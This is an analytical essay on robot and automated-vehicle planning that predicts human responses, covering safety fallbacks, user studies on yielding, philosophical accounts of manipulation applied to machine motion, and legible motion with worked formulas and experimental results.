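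A response model can allow for inattention. In a simulation in *Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans* (2025), the robot's forecast of the human's position spread out when the modeled human did not look ahead, and the robot became more cautious. The designer has to include inattentive people in the model, and the robot then loses time around everyone it can't distinguish from them.

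### How far a backup control protects people

If the person fails to move as SLIDE predicted and the robot can still brake in time, the wrong prediction causes only a delay. But SLIDE's calculation guarantees a safe action only for reactions within the predicted bounds. If the person reacts outside those bounds, the robot may have no safe action to fall back on.

Suppose the corridor robot moves at 0.5 m/s and needs half a second to react and another second to stop. In those 1.5 seconds, the robot covers 0.5 m and a person walking toward it at 1.6 m/s covers 2.4 m. To stop with half a meter to spare, the robot must begin reacting when they are 3.4 m apart. If it drives on until they are 2 m apart because it predicts that the person will step aside, and the person doesn't, the gap falls below half a meter while the robot is still moving at about 0.4 m/s.

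Pandya and colleagues propose a hybrid that would switch to the worst-case controller when predictions turn out to be poor. This switch could also come too late. The worst-case controller can guarantee safety only from states that are safe in the worst case, and SLIDE gains its speed by entering other states. The robot may already be in one of those when the person's behavior shows that the prediction was wrong.

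A more robust design would use the prediction to decide whether an attempt is worthwhile, and a worst-case calculation to decide when to abandon it. The corridor robot could set off along the wall if it predicts that the person will step aside, but brake at 3.4 m if they haven't. *Contingencies from Observations* (2021) applies similar reasoning to a left turn across traffic. A planner that assumes the oncoming driver will always yield is dangerous when the driver doesn't, and one that commits to a single fixed path won't enter the intersection. A contingent plan lets the car enter, show that it plans to turn, and complete the turn only if the driver yields. In the corridor, the drawback is that the robot also stops for people who would have stepped aside at 2 m, which loses some of the time that SLIDE saved.

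Even a timely stop can break a safety rule or injure someone. The person may walk past the stationary robot with five centimeters between them. The industrial standard allows this because it concerns hazardous moving parts, but a rule requiring half a meter from any person does not. *SHARP*, a paper on planning around fallbacks, describes typical ones as aggressive emergency maneuvers. A hard stop by a car can injure a passenger or a cyclist close behind. *Safety with Agency* (2025) describes planners that predict when their own safety override would activate and change course earlier to avoid it. The ride is smoother, but the override still needs enough space to act.

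### Trials with real people

Pandya and colleagues tested SLIDE only in simulation. Other researchers have since run trials in which real people interact with machines that plan using models of human responses. These machines do not solve SLIDE's game, but the trials show how well such models predict what people do.

People often do not give way as a model expects. Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, had 80 participants build block towers in pairs in a space 3.5 m square while a robot drove among them. The experiment used a slim 25 kg robot in Michigan and a bulky 227 kg one in Toulouse. At both sites, the robot did more to avoid collisions than the people did. In Michigan, people's movements on average made a collision slightly more likely. In Goyal and colleagues' hallway experiment, by contrast,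 people did most of the avoiding. The tasks may explain the difference, since the builders had blocks to place and some simply reached around the robot.

One of the prediction models in the experiment assumed that people and the robot would cooperate equally. Its predictions of people's positions were off by an average of 0.95 m in Toulouse and 1.51 m in Michigan, where assuming that people would stand still gave a smaller error (1.44 m). Stratton and colleagues suspect that people found the small robot easier to ignore, though the sites also differed in other ways. If they are right, predictions that people will give way are more accurate for imposing robots, which would give designers who rely on such predictions a reason to build robots that way.

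The same experiment measured what people lost in speed and comfort. The robot that visited the most workstations per second ignored people, so they had to go around it. At both sites, people walked faster when the robot took longer paths. In Toulouse, people felt more discomfort when the robot moved faster and more directly.

Drivers also differ in how they respond to the same machine. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025) tested a retuned version of the 2016 driving planner on 20 drivers in a virtual-reality merging task. The drivers believed that another participant was driving the other car in every trial. There were 11 collisions in 400 trials with the planner and 3 in 400 between humans. Scarì and colleagues report that the difference is not statistically significant, but a rate almost four times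 as high is still concerning. Drivers also spent longer watching the automated car and felt safe less often after meeting it.

Thirteen of the drivers noticed that some cars behaved differently. Five of them said they responded by taking the initiative, such as by speeding up to get ahead, and seven said they became more cautious. A model that predicts yielding would be right about the seven cautious drivers, but its mistake about the other five would be dangerous. The headsets showed no rear-view mirrors, which may have made merging harder with either kind of car.

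A model that keeps learning can track some of these differences. In *AToM*, Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025) had a robot and a person negotiate a doorway, using a model that updated its estimate of the person's speed and preferred distance as they moved. In simulation, a standard model without updating led to collisions in 7 of 15 rounds. In one of these, the model predicted that the human would swerve near the wall, so the robot went first. In the trial with real people, ten participants each went through the doorway 20 times with the updating robot, without a collision. One participant always went first after round 5, while another went first in rounds 6 to 11 and gave way after round 15. These 200 rounds are still compatible with a true collision rate of up to 1.5 percent, about the same as that of the simulated arms.

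Updating doesn't remove the need to choose a threshold. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026) found that pedestrians facing a real vehicle yielded in line with a game in which each side repeatedly decides whether to go on or give way. Their probability of yielding followed an S-shaped curve that approaches certainty without reaching it, so designers have to decide what chance of a pedestrian not yielding is small enough for the machine to ignore.

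Varga, Brand and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Decision-Making for Socially-Compliant Autonomous Driving*, let the prediction change the safety constraint itself. Until a pedestrian enters the crossing zone, their car's minimum distance is

d*_min = d_min × I(t), with I(t) = I(t₀) × 0.9^(K_d t) once the pedestrian stands waiting

I is the strength of the person's intention to cross, from 0 to 1, and K_d sets how quickly the car discounts it. The discount breaks the deadlock in which car and pedestrian each wait for the other. With K_d at 1 per second, ten seconds of waiting cut the required distance to 35 percent of its original value. Participants in the experiment signaled their intention with a joystick, but on a street the car would have to infer it from eye contact, gestures and posture. The car could therefore initially require a smaller distance for a blind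 person who gives none of the expected signs.

The 25 participants stood in a room with the street projected on one wall. When they hesitated and then let the car go first, an encounter with the new controller took 17.2 seconds on average, compared with 29.7 for a cautious car that ignored their intentions. When they hesitated and then crossed, the new controller saved only a second. It also left smaller safety margins, although one measure exaggerates the difference by giving very high scores to a car that has stopped. Fourteen of 24 participants said that a car following simple rules about intention behaved most appropriately, while five chose the new controller and five the cautious car. One participant felt safest with the cautious car because it always gave them the chance to cross. Varga and colleagues recommend that policymakers set minimum time gaps and require cautious behavior when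 a car is unsure what a pedestrian intends. A fixed minimum would also limit how much the car could reduce the distance it must keep from someone who is still waiting.

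## What makes an influence manipulative and when it is wrong

The planners described so far choose actions partly for their effect on people. Lazar and colleagues suggested that this is manipulation, but whether it is depends on how manipulation is defined. Philosophers also disagree about why manipulation is wrong, and the definition limits which explanations are available. If manipulation includes every influence other than rational persuasion and coercion, and if it is always wrong, then rational persuasion is the only permissible influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a radical conclusion that few would accept.

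### Hidden influence

In an influential definition quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) describe manipulation as hidden influence, which the target is not consciously aware of and could not easily become aware of. Framing effects are the best case for this definition. Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more often when told it has a 90 percent survival rate than when told it has a 10 percent fatality rate. A surgeon who picks the wording for its effect relies on the patient not noticing, and patients can't correct for an influence they haven't noticed.

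Guilt trips are the main counterexample to the view that manipulation must be hidden. Jongepier and Klenk (2022) point out in *Online manipulation* that people can know someone is working on their guilt, feel the guilt anyway and act on it. People also complain about obviously manipulative advertisements, which would make no sense if manipulation had to be hidden. Defenders of the view can reply that open pressure is really coercion, or that only the influencer's purpose needs to be hidden. The second reply fits Lazar's automated cars, which slow down to clear a lane, because the drivers behind can see the slow car but not the reason for it, but it does not fit a teenager nagging for a new phone, whose purpose is obvious.

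### Trickery

*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) compares a manipulator to someone adjusting another person's psychological levers. The levers are belief, desire and emotion, and each has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what the person thinks there is most reason to do, and emotions should fit the situation. To manipulate someone is to try to move a lever away from its ideal setting, which covers much more than lying. In one of Noggle's cases, Jack and Jill are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays. Jack reminds Jill that her employer may lay people off, which is true but irrelevant to the decision, so that she will be too anxious to stand up to him.

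The ideal here is what the influencer thinks is ideal for the target, just as lying depends on what the liar believes. The same method can therefore be manipulation or honest counsel. Someone who describes starving children in vivid detail to make a listener feel as sad as the speaker thinks the facts warrant is not manipulating them. Likewise, a robot's horn is manipulative if its designer makes it more alarming than they think the danger warrants so that people clear the path faster, but not if they match the alarm to the danger. Anne Barnhill's version of the account adds that the influence typically, or probably, goes against the target's self-interest.

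Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, offers several counterexamples. In one, a politician who cares nothing for the environment wins votes by giving good arguments for protecting it. The voters reason well and their beliefs are true, yet the politician seems to manipulate them. In another, a bad cook tells his wife that he will hurt himself if she doesn't eat her lunch. She need not believe anything false or feel anything inappropriate when she eats it.

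### Pressure

The cook's wife better fits an account that Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave in 1986. In their example, a physician makes clear that a patient's refusal to take a drug would be upsetting. The patient is intimidated and takes the drug to stay on good terms with the physician. The physician hasn't persuaded the patient, who isn't convinced that taking the drug is the best course. Nor is this coercion, since refusing would be awkward but not overwhelmingly difficult. Faden and her colleagues place manipulation between the two.

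Misdirection is a counterexample to the view that all manipulation works by pressure, since a conjurer or a feinting robot puts no pressure on anyone. Most defenders of the pressure account claim only that pressure is one way to manipulate. Even that may be too broad, because ten cars stuck behind a slow driver put pressure on that driver, though the people in them may only be waiting. Joel Rudinow, who wrote one of the earliest philosophical papers on manipulation, therefore counted pressure as manipulative only if the influencer aims it at a supposed weakness of the target. This restriction matters for cars that learn about individual drivers. A car that cuts in wherever it finds a large enough gap pressures all drivers alike, but one that has learned to recognize nervous drivers and cuts in only ahead of them exploits a weakness. The second car may also have fewer collisions, in which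 case it would look better if judged on safety alone.

### What trickery and pressure might have in common

Defining manipulation as "trickery or pressure" covers most cases but doesn't explain why one word applies to both. *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020) proposes that manipulative pressure works only on people who act akratically, meaning against their own judgment of what is best. Parents who buy their teenager a phone to end the nagging, while still thinking it a bad idea, make a mistake in action, just as the victim of a trick makes a mistake in belief. On this view, manipulation is an attempt to get someone to make a mistake. Noggle discusses the resulting theory in *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (2026) and defends it at length in a 2025 book. The theory has difficulty with a parent who reasonably decides that a quiet evening is worth the price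 of a phone, because that parent makes no mistake even though the teenager used the same tactic.

Massimo Renzo (2025) argues that manipulators exploit a person's capacity to act on reasons, rather than bypassing it, to undermine that person's efforts to respond to those reasons. A feint fits this account well. The pedestrian sees the robot turn toward a room, sensibly steps across to walk around it, and so clears the path the robot needed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to accounts of this type because there are many kinds of reason and it is unclear which kind counts. Suppose a car cuts in front of a driver but would pull back if the driver held their speed. Braking is the right response given what the driver can see, but unnecessary given all the facts. Whether the car undermined the driver's response to reasons depends on which standard applies.

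Klenk looks at how the influencer chose the method. Persuaders want people to change their minds because they see a reason to, so a persuader would drop a method that did not reveal reasons. Manipulators choose whatever works and are careless about whether it reveals reasons. Klenk compares this with the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech without regard for the truth. The account covers the environmental politician, the cook and people who sulk without any plan. Anyone with access to a planner could also test it for this carelessness by changing the simulated driver so that a maneuver tells the driver nothing but still gets the same response, then checking whether the planner still chooses that maneuver. The 2016 driving planner would, because its reward depends on what the driver does and not on what the driver understands.

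Ordinary kindness fails the test too. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, challenges a related definition by Moti Gorin with the example of a friendly pat on a colleague's shoulder. The pat does not help the colleague see any reason, yet nobody would call it manipulation. Klenk accepts that much manipulation is harmless, including some between lovers or between parents and young children, and holds that whether it is wrong depends on the context.

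The table applies these accounts to three maneuvers, leaving aside for now whether a machine needs intentions to manipulate.

| Account | Robot feints toward a side room | Robot drives at a person but would brake in time | Car backs up so that a driver goes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Yes | Partly: the approach is visible, the readiness to brake is not | No |
| Trickery | Yes | Yes, if it aims at more fear than the danger warrants | No |
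| Pressure | No | Yes, unless it amounts to coercion | No |
| Induced mistake | Yes | Yes, if the person wrongly thinks it won't stop | No |
| Misused agency | Yes | Depends on which reasons count | No |
| Carelessness | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Doing without a definition

Cohen concludes from the failure of all these definitions that no definition exists. On this view, manipulation is a cluster concept, which people apply by resemblance to clear cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the features Cohen thinks matter, including getting into the target's head, exploiting vulnerabilities, a lack of transparency, unwanted effects on the target and departures from what people expect in the situation. No feature is necessary, and most come in degrees.

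Cohen's best evidence is a pair of stories about a party. In the first, Dina asks David whether she should go, and he truthfully tells her that it would be good for her career. He also hopes that she will bring a friend he likes. In the second, David knows that Dina is attracted to him, and he approaches her with the same advice and the same hope. Only the second story looks like manipulation, although the advice is equally good in both. A formal definition would need to include who started the conversation, and the next pair of stories would require adding some other detail.

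However, an engineer can't program a resemblance to clear cases, and a regulator can't easily enforce a rule based on one. Barnhill suggests identifying the feature that makes people call an influence manipulative, and then asking whether that feature is a problem. This works reasonably well for machines. For example, people may disagree about whether a robot manipulates pedestrians by driving at them, but still agree that it frightens pedestrians more than it should.

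### Changing someone's mind or changing their situation

Robots and cars influence people mostly by moving, which changes the situation people are in. Some philosophers don't count changing someone's situation as manipulation. In Rudinow's example, a man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward pretends to a police officer that he is about to kill himself. The officer believes him and asks the ward to admit him. The psychiatrist sees through the act, but hospital rules force her to admit him at the officer's request. The man changed the officer's mind but only the psychiatrist's situation. Noggle compares this to the difference between riding a horse and herding cattle, and would call what the man did to the psychiatrist "maneuvering." By this standard, an automated car that straddles two lanes maneuvers the driver behind it but doesn't manipulate anyone.

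The line is hard to draw, because people often change someone's mind by changing something outside it. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago makes Othello suspect his wife by having her handkerchief turn up in the wrong place. A moving robot nearly always changes both a person's surroundings and their beliefs, since it takes up floor space and also shows, truly or falsely, where it is going.

One way to separate the two effects is to imagine a person who knows everything about the machine, including its next move and how well it brakes. That person would still change lanes to get around the straddling car, so the car influences people by changing their situation. But the same person could walk calmly toward a robot that will stop half a meter away. If such a robot makes people jump aside, it does so by affecting their minds, even though it only rolls forward.

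An influence can be wrong even if it changes only the situation people are in. Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, cites Langdon Winner's description of underpasses deliberately built low, which kept certain classes of people from reaching places for recreation, such as the beach, without tricking anyone.

### Manipulation without a manipulator

Noggle's 1996 account of manipulation requires an intention to lead someone astray. One argument for this requirement is that forbidding people to manipulate makes little sense if they can't tell when they are doing it. A person who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat isn't lying, and by the same reasoning a planner with no intentions can't manipulate.

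Other philosophers require less. Marcia Baron thinks someone can manipulate by aiming to get another person to do something while being reckless about how. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who she feels neglect her. Joan makes them feel guilty without consciously intending to, and Manne thinks this is still manipulation. But Joan and Baron's manipulator have minds, so these examples don't settle whether software can manipulate.

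The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers an algorithm that tests variations of a website and keeps those that increase a target behavior. The algorithm may settle on tactics that would clearly be manipulative if a person had chosen them. One could say that manipulation needs no intention, that the algorithm only does something similar to manipulation, or that it manipulates because nothing in it reflects any concern for how its influence works. One could also blame the designer for not taking enough care to prevent the result, even if the designer didn't want it.

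In many cases, a careless designer is to blame. The first designer to reward a car only for its own progress could fairly have been surprised when it cut in front of people, but anyone who uses the method now should know about this behavior. A designer might also take every reasonable precaution and still end up with a robot that frightens people out of its way, in which case nobody would be at fault but the people would be just as frightened.

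Klenk therefore starts from the person being influenced. If Iago turned out to be a cyborg, Othello's belief that his wife has betrayed him would be just as false, and he would have come to it in the same way. Klenk proposes that behavior is manipulated if an injustice explains it, and machines can cause injustices without intending anything. On this proposal, we must know what people are owed before we can recognize manipulation. Flirting and experiments on willing volunteers are awkward cases because it is hard to see what the injustice is, but Klenk replies that an injustice can be small.

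For machines, it is more useful to judge the influence first and assign responsibility afterward. We can measure whether a robot's motion misleads people, and how much worse off they are if they refuse to give way, without deciding whether the robot has intentions. Who should be held responsible for the result depends on what the designer and the operator knew and could have changed.

### Why manipulation is wrong

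The simplest explanation of why manipulation is wrong is that it causes harm, as when Iago manipulates Othello into killing his wife. But if harm were the only reason, people would have no basis for objecting to manipulation that does them good, and they do object to it.

Many philosophers say instead that manipulation undermines autonomy, a person's ability to govern their own life. Sarah Buss (2005) disagrees. She argues that manipulators usually rely on their targets to make a choice, so they don't take the choice away. She also argues that an autonomous person would not rationally reject all manipulation, since romantic love, for example, involves a good deal of it. One reply is that false beliefs make people worse at reaching the goals they have chosen for themselves, which is a kind of loss of autonomy. The pedestrian who falls for a feint freely chooses where to step, but moves out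 of the robot's way when they wanted to get past it.

The autonomy account also has trouble with manipulation that supports a person's own decision. Suppose someone has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to return, and a friend guilt-trips them into staying away. The friend may well be right, but another way of stopping them would still have been better. That is hard to explain if the guilt trip only protected the person's autonomy. A defender could answer that it reduced their autonomy at the time and increased it over the following years.

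A third explanation is that manipulators treat people as things to operate. Claudia Mills (1995) writes that manipulators use reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers." The 2016 driving planner fits this description quite closely because it uses the driver's preferences only to predict the driver's actions. Its derivative ∂u_H*/∂u_R measures how much the driver's action changes for each small change in the car's, which is the information needed to use the car's action as a causal lever.

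The car in Sadigh's model differs from Mills's manipulator, who passes off bad reasons as good ones. Drivers in the model know the car's plan, so the car never gives them a bad reason. It changes which actions are worth taking, as someone does by parking across a driveway. Real drivers can misread the plan, but the planner isn't designed to exploit that.

Predicting how people will react is also not disrespectful in itself. A considerate driver who leaves a gap for someone predicts that they will use it, as Wang and colleagues' car did when it made room for a merging driver. With the same mathematics, a car can make room for people or push them aside, depending on the reward the designer chose. Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation and Respect for Persons*, agrees that manipulating people means treating them as if they were machines but denies that this always shows disrespect.

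Sophie Gibert (2023) holds that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right, not in itself. *Manipulation in Work and Play* (Parmer 2024) describes the cases behind this view. A saleswoman shows a customer the suits first so that the sweaters and ties will seem cheap. A basketball player taunts an opponent for playing it safe, and the opponent starts taking bad shots. Both make someone reason worse, but Gibert thinks neither wrongs anyone.

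Parmer replies that such tactics are morally controversial, and that when they are acceptable, the conventions of the competition may explain why. In another case, Molly and Sue both like Tom, who is short. Molly tells him, truthfully, that Sue has only dated tall men, hoping he will conclude that Sue isn't interested. Gibert says this is wrong because Tom has a right not to be misled. Parmer objects that Gibert has no general theory of such rights, and so can introduce a new right whenever a case requires one.

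This objection is weaker on the road, where traffic law already determines who has the right of way. If a car makes a driver give up their right of way, we can identify the right at stake without a theory of manipulation. Corridors and sidewalks have fewer settled rules, so Gibert's view gives less guidance there.

### How wrong it is

Few philosophers hold the absolute view that no benefit can justify manipulation, because manipulation sometimes seems right. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a captured terrorist has hidden a bomb in a city, and an interrogator who finds it by playing on the terrorist's emotions seems to do the right thing.

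The wrong might instead be outweighable, or *pro tanto*. Manipulation then always counts against a method, but something weightier can justify using it. The interrogator should still prefer an honest method if one would work as well. Or the wrong might be defeasible, or *prima facie*. Manipulation is then presumably wrong, but in some situations the presumption doesn't hold and nothing counts against the method. Baron combines the two views, holding that a trick in a game is not wrong to any degree, while a trick that saves a city is wrong to some degree but justified. A robot that fools its opponent at hide-and-seek therefore needs no justification, but a hospital robot that bluffs visitors out of its way because it is carrying blood needs a good one, and its designer should have tried a spoken request first.

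If manipulation is absolutely wrong, an engineer would forbid it with a constraint that the planner must never break. If the wrong can be outweighed, the engineer would use a penalty that a large enough gain can exceed. If the wrong is defeasible, meaning that some conditions remove it, the engineer would write a rule that those conditions switch off. If the designer sets the penalty too low, the planner will manipulate people whenever doing so saves a few seconds.

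Cohen argues in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation* that manipulation is not wrong, even in a sense that other considerations could outweigh. Cohen calls it a "social lubricant" that helps people cooperate and understand one another where argument would fail. Much of this disagreement comes from Cohen's broad use of the word, which covers even easing someone's insecurity so that a conversation goes better. Someone who uses the word only for influence that misleads people or wears them down can agree that easing insecurity is harmless and still presume that manipulation is wrong.

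### Influence for the person's own safety

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill discusses a person about to step onto an unsafe bridge. Someone who knows this and has no time to warn the person may seize them and turn them back. Mill thinks this does not really infringe the person's liberty, because liberty consists in doing what one desires, and the person does not desire to fall into the river. But if there is only a risk of harm, he thinks others should warn the person and let them decide, unless they are a child, delirious or too absorbed to think clearly.

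Suppose a warehouse robot detects someone walking toward an open loading bay while reading a phone. If there is time, it should warn them. If there isn't, by Mill's reasoning, it may block their way. But the robot is never certain. If one approach in a thousand is really dangerous, and the robot detects every dangerous one but also raises a false alarm at 1 percent of the others, about ten of every eleven alarms will be false. Blocking ten people needlessly may be justified to prevent a bad fall. If there is time to speak, though, a warning delays those ten people by a second or two and leaves the decision with them.

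The robot might also turn the person around without touching them, by playing a recorded cry for help behind them. The person will soon be glad it did. Noggle accepts that manipulating someone for their own good may sometimes be permissible when nothing else would work, depending on how much is at stake. But if a machine did this routinely, the people who work near it would learn to ignore cries for help.

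Mill's argument does not extend to making people better off by their own standards when they are in no danger. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) cautions that manipulation deprives people of agency and replaces their choices with those of outsiders, who are likely to know less about their lives. An outsider can easily misjudge what someone wants. When Wang and colleagues' car only observed the driver behind it, it badly underestimated the speed that driver wanted, because the car itself was slowing the driver down.

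The bridge also differs from most encounters with robots because the person who turns the walker back did not make the bridge unsafe. A robot driving down a corridor is itself the danger, and it can remove the danger by stopping. Its operator therefore can't justify frightening people out of its path by saying that they are safer against the wall. That justification works only when the machine can't make them safe by changing what it does, as with the overloaded robot rolling down a ramp.

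### Five questions to ask of any influence

People who accept different accounts of manipulation can still put the same questions to a machine's influence.

- Is it open? People should be able to find out, without much effort, that the machine is influencing them and what it is trying to achieve.
- Is it true? This applies to motion as well as words, since a robot can mislead someone without a single false sentence.
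- What does refusal cost? The comparison is with what the person was entitled to before the machine arrived.
- Whom does it serve? It may be the person, the operator, or someone else, such as a patient waiting for blood.
- Was a milder means available? Stopping, waiting or going around all count.

An influence that does well on one question can still be wrong because it does badly on another. A robot that announces "I will not stop" and means it is open and truthful, but it could put a person who refuses to move in the hospital.

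The automated cars that slow down to clear a lane are a more mixed case. Drivers can see a car slowing but not why. The car sends no false signal, though drivers may think it has engine trouble. Drivers who stay in the lane lose time, and one who doesn't notice the car slowing could hit it. The extra capacity benefits everyone on the road, including the drivers who had to move, but for them it may not make up for the delay. A sign reserving the lane for automated cars would be milder and would also give drivers the reason, so the operator should have to show that a sign doesn't work before using the cars to pressure drivers into changing lanes.

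## Signaling by motion that shows the machine's goal

A sign that reserves a lane gives drivers a reason to leave it. Robots rarely carry signs, but people infer where a robot is going from how it moves. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (2013), by Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa, develops a theory of these inferences. It distinguishes legibility from predictability, which engineers had often treated as the same quality.

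### From motion to goal and from goal to motion

Legible motion lets an observer infer the robot's goal quickly and confidently, while predictable motion matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. Suppose a robot arm is reaching for a blue cup with a red cup nearby. The person who asked for the blue cup expects the arm to go straight to it. Someone across the table who didn't hear the request can identify the goal sooner if the arm swings wide of the red cup at the start.

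Both inferences assume that the observer expects the robot to be efficient. If C is the cost of a path, such as its length, the probability of a path given a goal is proportional to exp(−C), so the cheapest path is the most predictable. Bayes' rule turns this around. Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa (2016), in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, write the probability that a robot which started at S and has reached Q is heading for goal G as

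P(G | S→Q) ∝ P(G) · exp(−C(S→Q) − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))

V_G(X) is the cost of the lowest-cost path from X to G, and P(G) is how likely the observer thought G was before seeing the motion. The fraction compares the cost of the path so far plus the lowest cost of finishing at G with the lowest cost of reaching G from the starting point. If the path so far would be a wasteful way to reach G, G becomes improbable.

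Suppose the cost is path length multiplied by 5. A robot starts at (0, 0), and its goal is equally likely to be at (1, 3) or (−1, 3). Both are 3.16 from the start, so only the remaining distances matter. The straight path to the right-hand goal passes (0.33, 1), which is 2.11 from that goal and 2.40 from the other. The probability of the right-hand goal is then

1 / (1 + exp(−5 × (2.40 − 2.11))) ≈ 0.81

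An exaggerated path through (0.6, 1) leaves distances of 2.04 and 2.56, which raises the probability to about 0.93 and makes the path more legible. It is only 1.4 percent longer than the straight path, but it is less predictable, because an observer who already knew the goal would consider it about 0.8 times as likely as the straight path.

The legibility score averages this probability over the whole motion:

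Legibility = ∫ P(G_R | S→x(t)) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt, with f(t) = T − t

G_R is the robot's real goal, x(t) is its position at time t, and T is the total time. The weight f(t) is largest at the start because early information is the most useful to people. We can approximate the score by evaluating both paths at heights 0, 1 and 2, with weights 3, 2 and 1. The straight path scores (3 × 0.50 + 2 × 0.81 + 1 × 0.99) / 6 ≈ 0.69, and the exaggerated path scores about 0.73.

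The factor of 5 reflects how closely the observer follows the motion. Goyal and colleagues write it as 1/λ, where λ is the observer's inattention. With a factor of 1, the probabilities at height 1 fall to 0.57 and 0.63. As λ grows without limit, the observer can only guess.

### People who watch and people who walk

In the 2013 experiment, people watched recordings of reaches toward one of two objects and predicted the goal before the motion ended. A motion counted as more legible if it led to earlier and more confident correct predictions. According to a summary by Nikolaidis and colleagues, people inferred the goal sooner from motion with a higher legibility score. The viewers' only task was to guess the goal, and they weren't in the robot's way.

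Legible motion can also make tasks take longer. In an experiment reported in *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), people shared control of a robot with software that inferred their goal and showed its inference through the robot's motion. Users put in 27 percent less effort because they could see when the inference was right and leave the rest to the robot. But the tasks took 11.1 seconds on average instead of 9.9.

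In a hallway, showing the destination hardly helps, because a robot coming the other way is obviously going to the far end and the most efficient path there is already the most legible. A walker needs to know which side the robot will pass on. The five programs in Goyal and colleagues' hallway experiment differed in whether the robot's motion showed its destination, the side it would pass on, or neither.

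The destination program treated the two ends of the hallway as possible goals. The fixed-side program used artificial goals to the left and right of the hallway's end, like the two goals in the example above. It picked a side at random and kept to it throughout the encounter. The adaptive-side program used the walker's path to infer which side the walker preferred, then showed that the robot would take the other. Social Momentum, an older method, treats the walker and robot as two bodies rotating around each other. The direction of rotation determines the side on which they pass, and the robot moves to reinforce whichever direction is emerging. The fifth program had no term for legibility.

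| Program | Comfortable gap settled before closest approach | Robot's share of avoidance | Competence (of 9) | Discomfort (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Momentum | 1.63 s | 23% | 5.75 | 2.52 |
| Adaptive side | 1.16 s | 19% | 5.66 | 2.30 |
| Fixed side | 1.22 s | 18% | 5.05 | 2.95 |
| No signal | 0.28 s | 14% | 5.05 | 2.53 |
| Destination | 0.08 s | 9% | 4.62 | 3.09 |

The times come from a calculation of how close the two would get if both kept their current velocity. If Δp is their relative position and Δv their relative velocity, they would be closest after τ = −Δp·Δv / |Δv|² seconds, at a distance of |Δp + τΔv|. Goyal and colleagues counted an encounter as settled once this center-to-center distance stayed above 0.8 m. They chose this measure after the experiment, so the result is weaker evidence than one from a test planned in advance, although the ranking held for thresholds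 between 0.6 and 1.0 m.

Goyal and colleagues made three predictions, and each was only partly right. The first was that every form of legible motion would do better than no signal. The three programs that showed a passing side made people walk more smoothly, with fewer abrupt changes of speed, but the destination program did not. The second was that showing a side would work better than showing a destination. This held for smoothness, but in the ratings only the two adaptive programs beat the destination program. The third was that adapting to the walker would work better than keeping to a fixed side. People rated the adaptive programs as more competent, but they didn't walk measurably more smoothly.

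The fixed-side program is the closest to a pure signal, because it showed its side clearly and ignored the walker's preference. It helped people coordinate but didn't win their approval, and one participant complained that it "didn't adapt to my walking style." The adaptive programs both signaled a side and took the walker's preference into account, and the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

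People settled encounters about a second earlier under the fixed-side program than with no signal, and convention doesn't explain the difference. The person and the machine passed on the conventional side in only 51 percent of fixed-side encounters, compared with 76 percent of encounters with no signal and 69 percent across all programs.

On one planned measure, people were about equally likely under every program to agree that they could quickly tell where the robot wanted to go. Perhaps they took the question to be about its destination, which was never in doubt.

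### Walkers with something else on their minds

For a second study, Goyal and colleagues recruited another 45 people, who listened to a recorded passage while walking and answered questions about it on a phone. The task was demanding enough to slow their walking from 1.11 to 0.96 m/s. They encountered three of the programs: Social Momentum, the adaptive-side program and the one with no signal.

Legible motion helped distracted people, but it didn't help them more than it helped attentive people, which the researchers had expected it to do. Distracted people settled encounters 2.35 seconds before the closest approach under Social Momentum, 1.78 seconds under the adaptive-side program and 0.81 seconds with no signal. They also changed speed less abruptly under Social Momentum than with no signal. Lead times were longer than when people were attentive, but part of that increase has nothing to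 do with signals, since it also occurred without one. With no signal, the robot's share of the avoidance rose from 14 to 20 percent, which suggests that distracted people left more of the avoiding to the robot.

The distracted walkers' ratings did not differ significantly between the programs. Goyal and colleagues suggest that people may have responded to motion at the edge of their attention without consciously working out the robot's goal. If so, the walkers benefited from a signal they hardly noticed, which is encouraging for safety but makes the signal look less like a reason that people weigh.

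The walkers in both studies were young, with an average age of about 23, and the robot was slow. A faster robot would give distracted people less time to recover from a missed signal.

### Clutter, viewpoint and several observers

Exaggeration can backfire when there are more than two possible goals. Adding a third goal at (2, 3) to the worked example lowers the probability of the real goal, measured at height 1, from 0.81 to 0.50 on the straight path and from 0.93 to 0.43 on the exaggerated path. On the exaggerated path, the new goal becomes the most likely, at 0.53. Swinging to the right makes the goal on the left less likely but also makes the new goal, further to the right, more likely.

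Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Clutter*, tested how well 40 people could tell which object a robot arm was reaching for on a table with 5 objects and on one with 20. The robot stopped partway, and participants ranked the objects it might be reaching for. One planner kept the hand high and then dropped it onto the target, while the other steered it around the non-target objects. With both planners, guesses were significantly further from the right object on the cluttered table. The two planners did equally well with 5 objects, but steering around objects was clearly better with 20. Many participants also found sharp turns confusing and asked for smoother or straighter motion.

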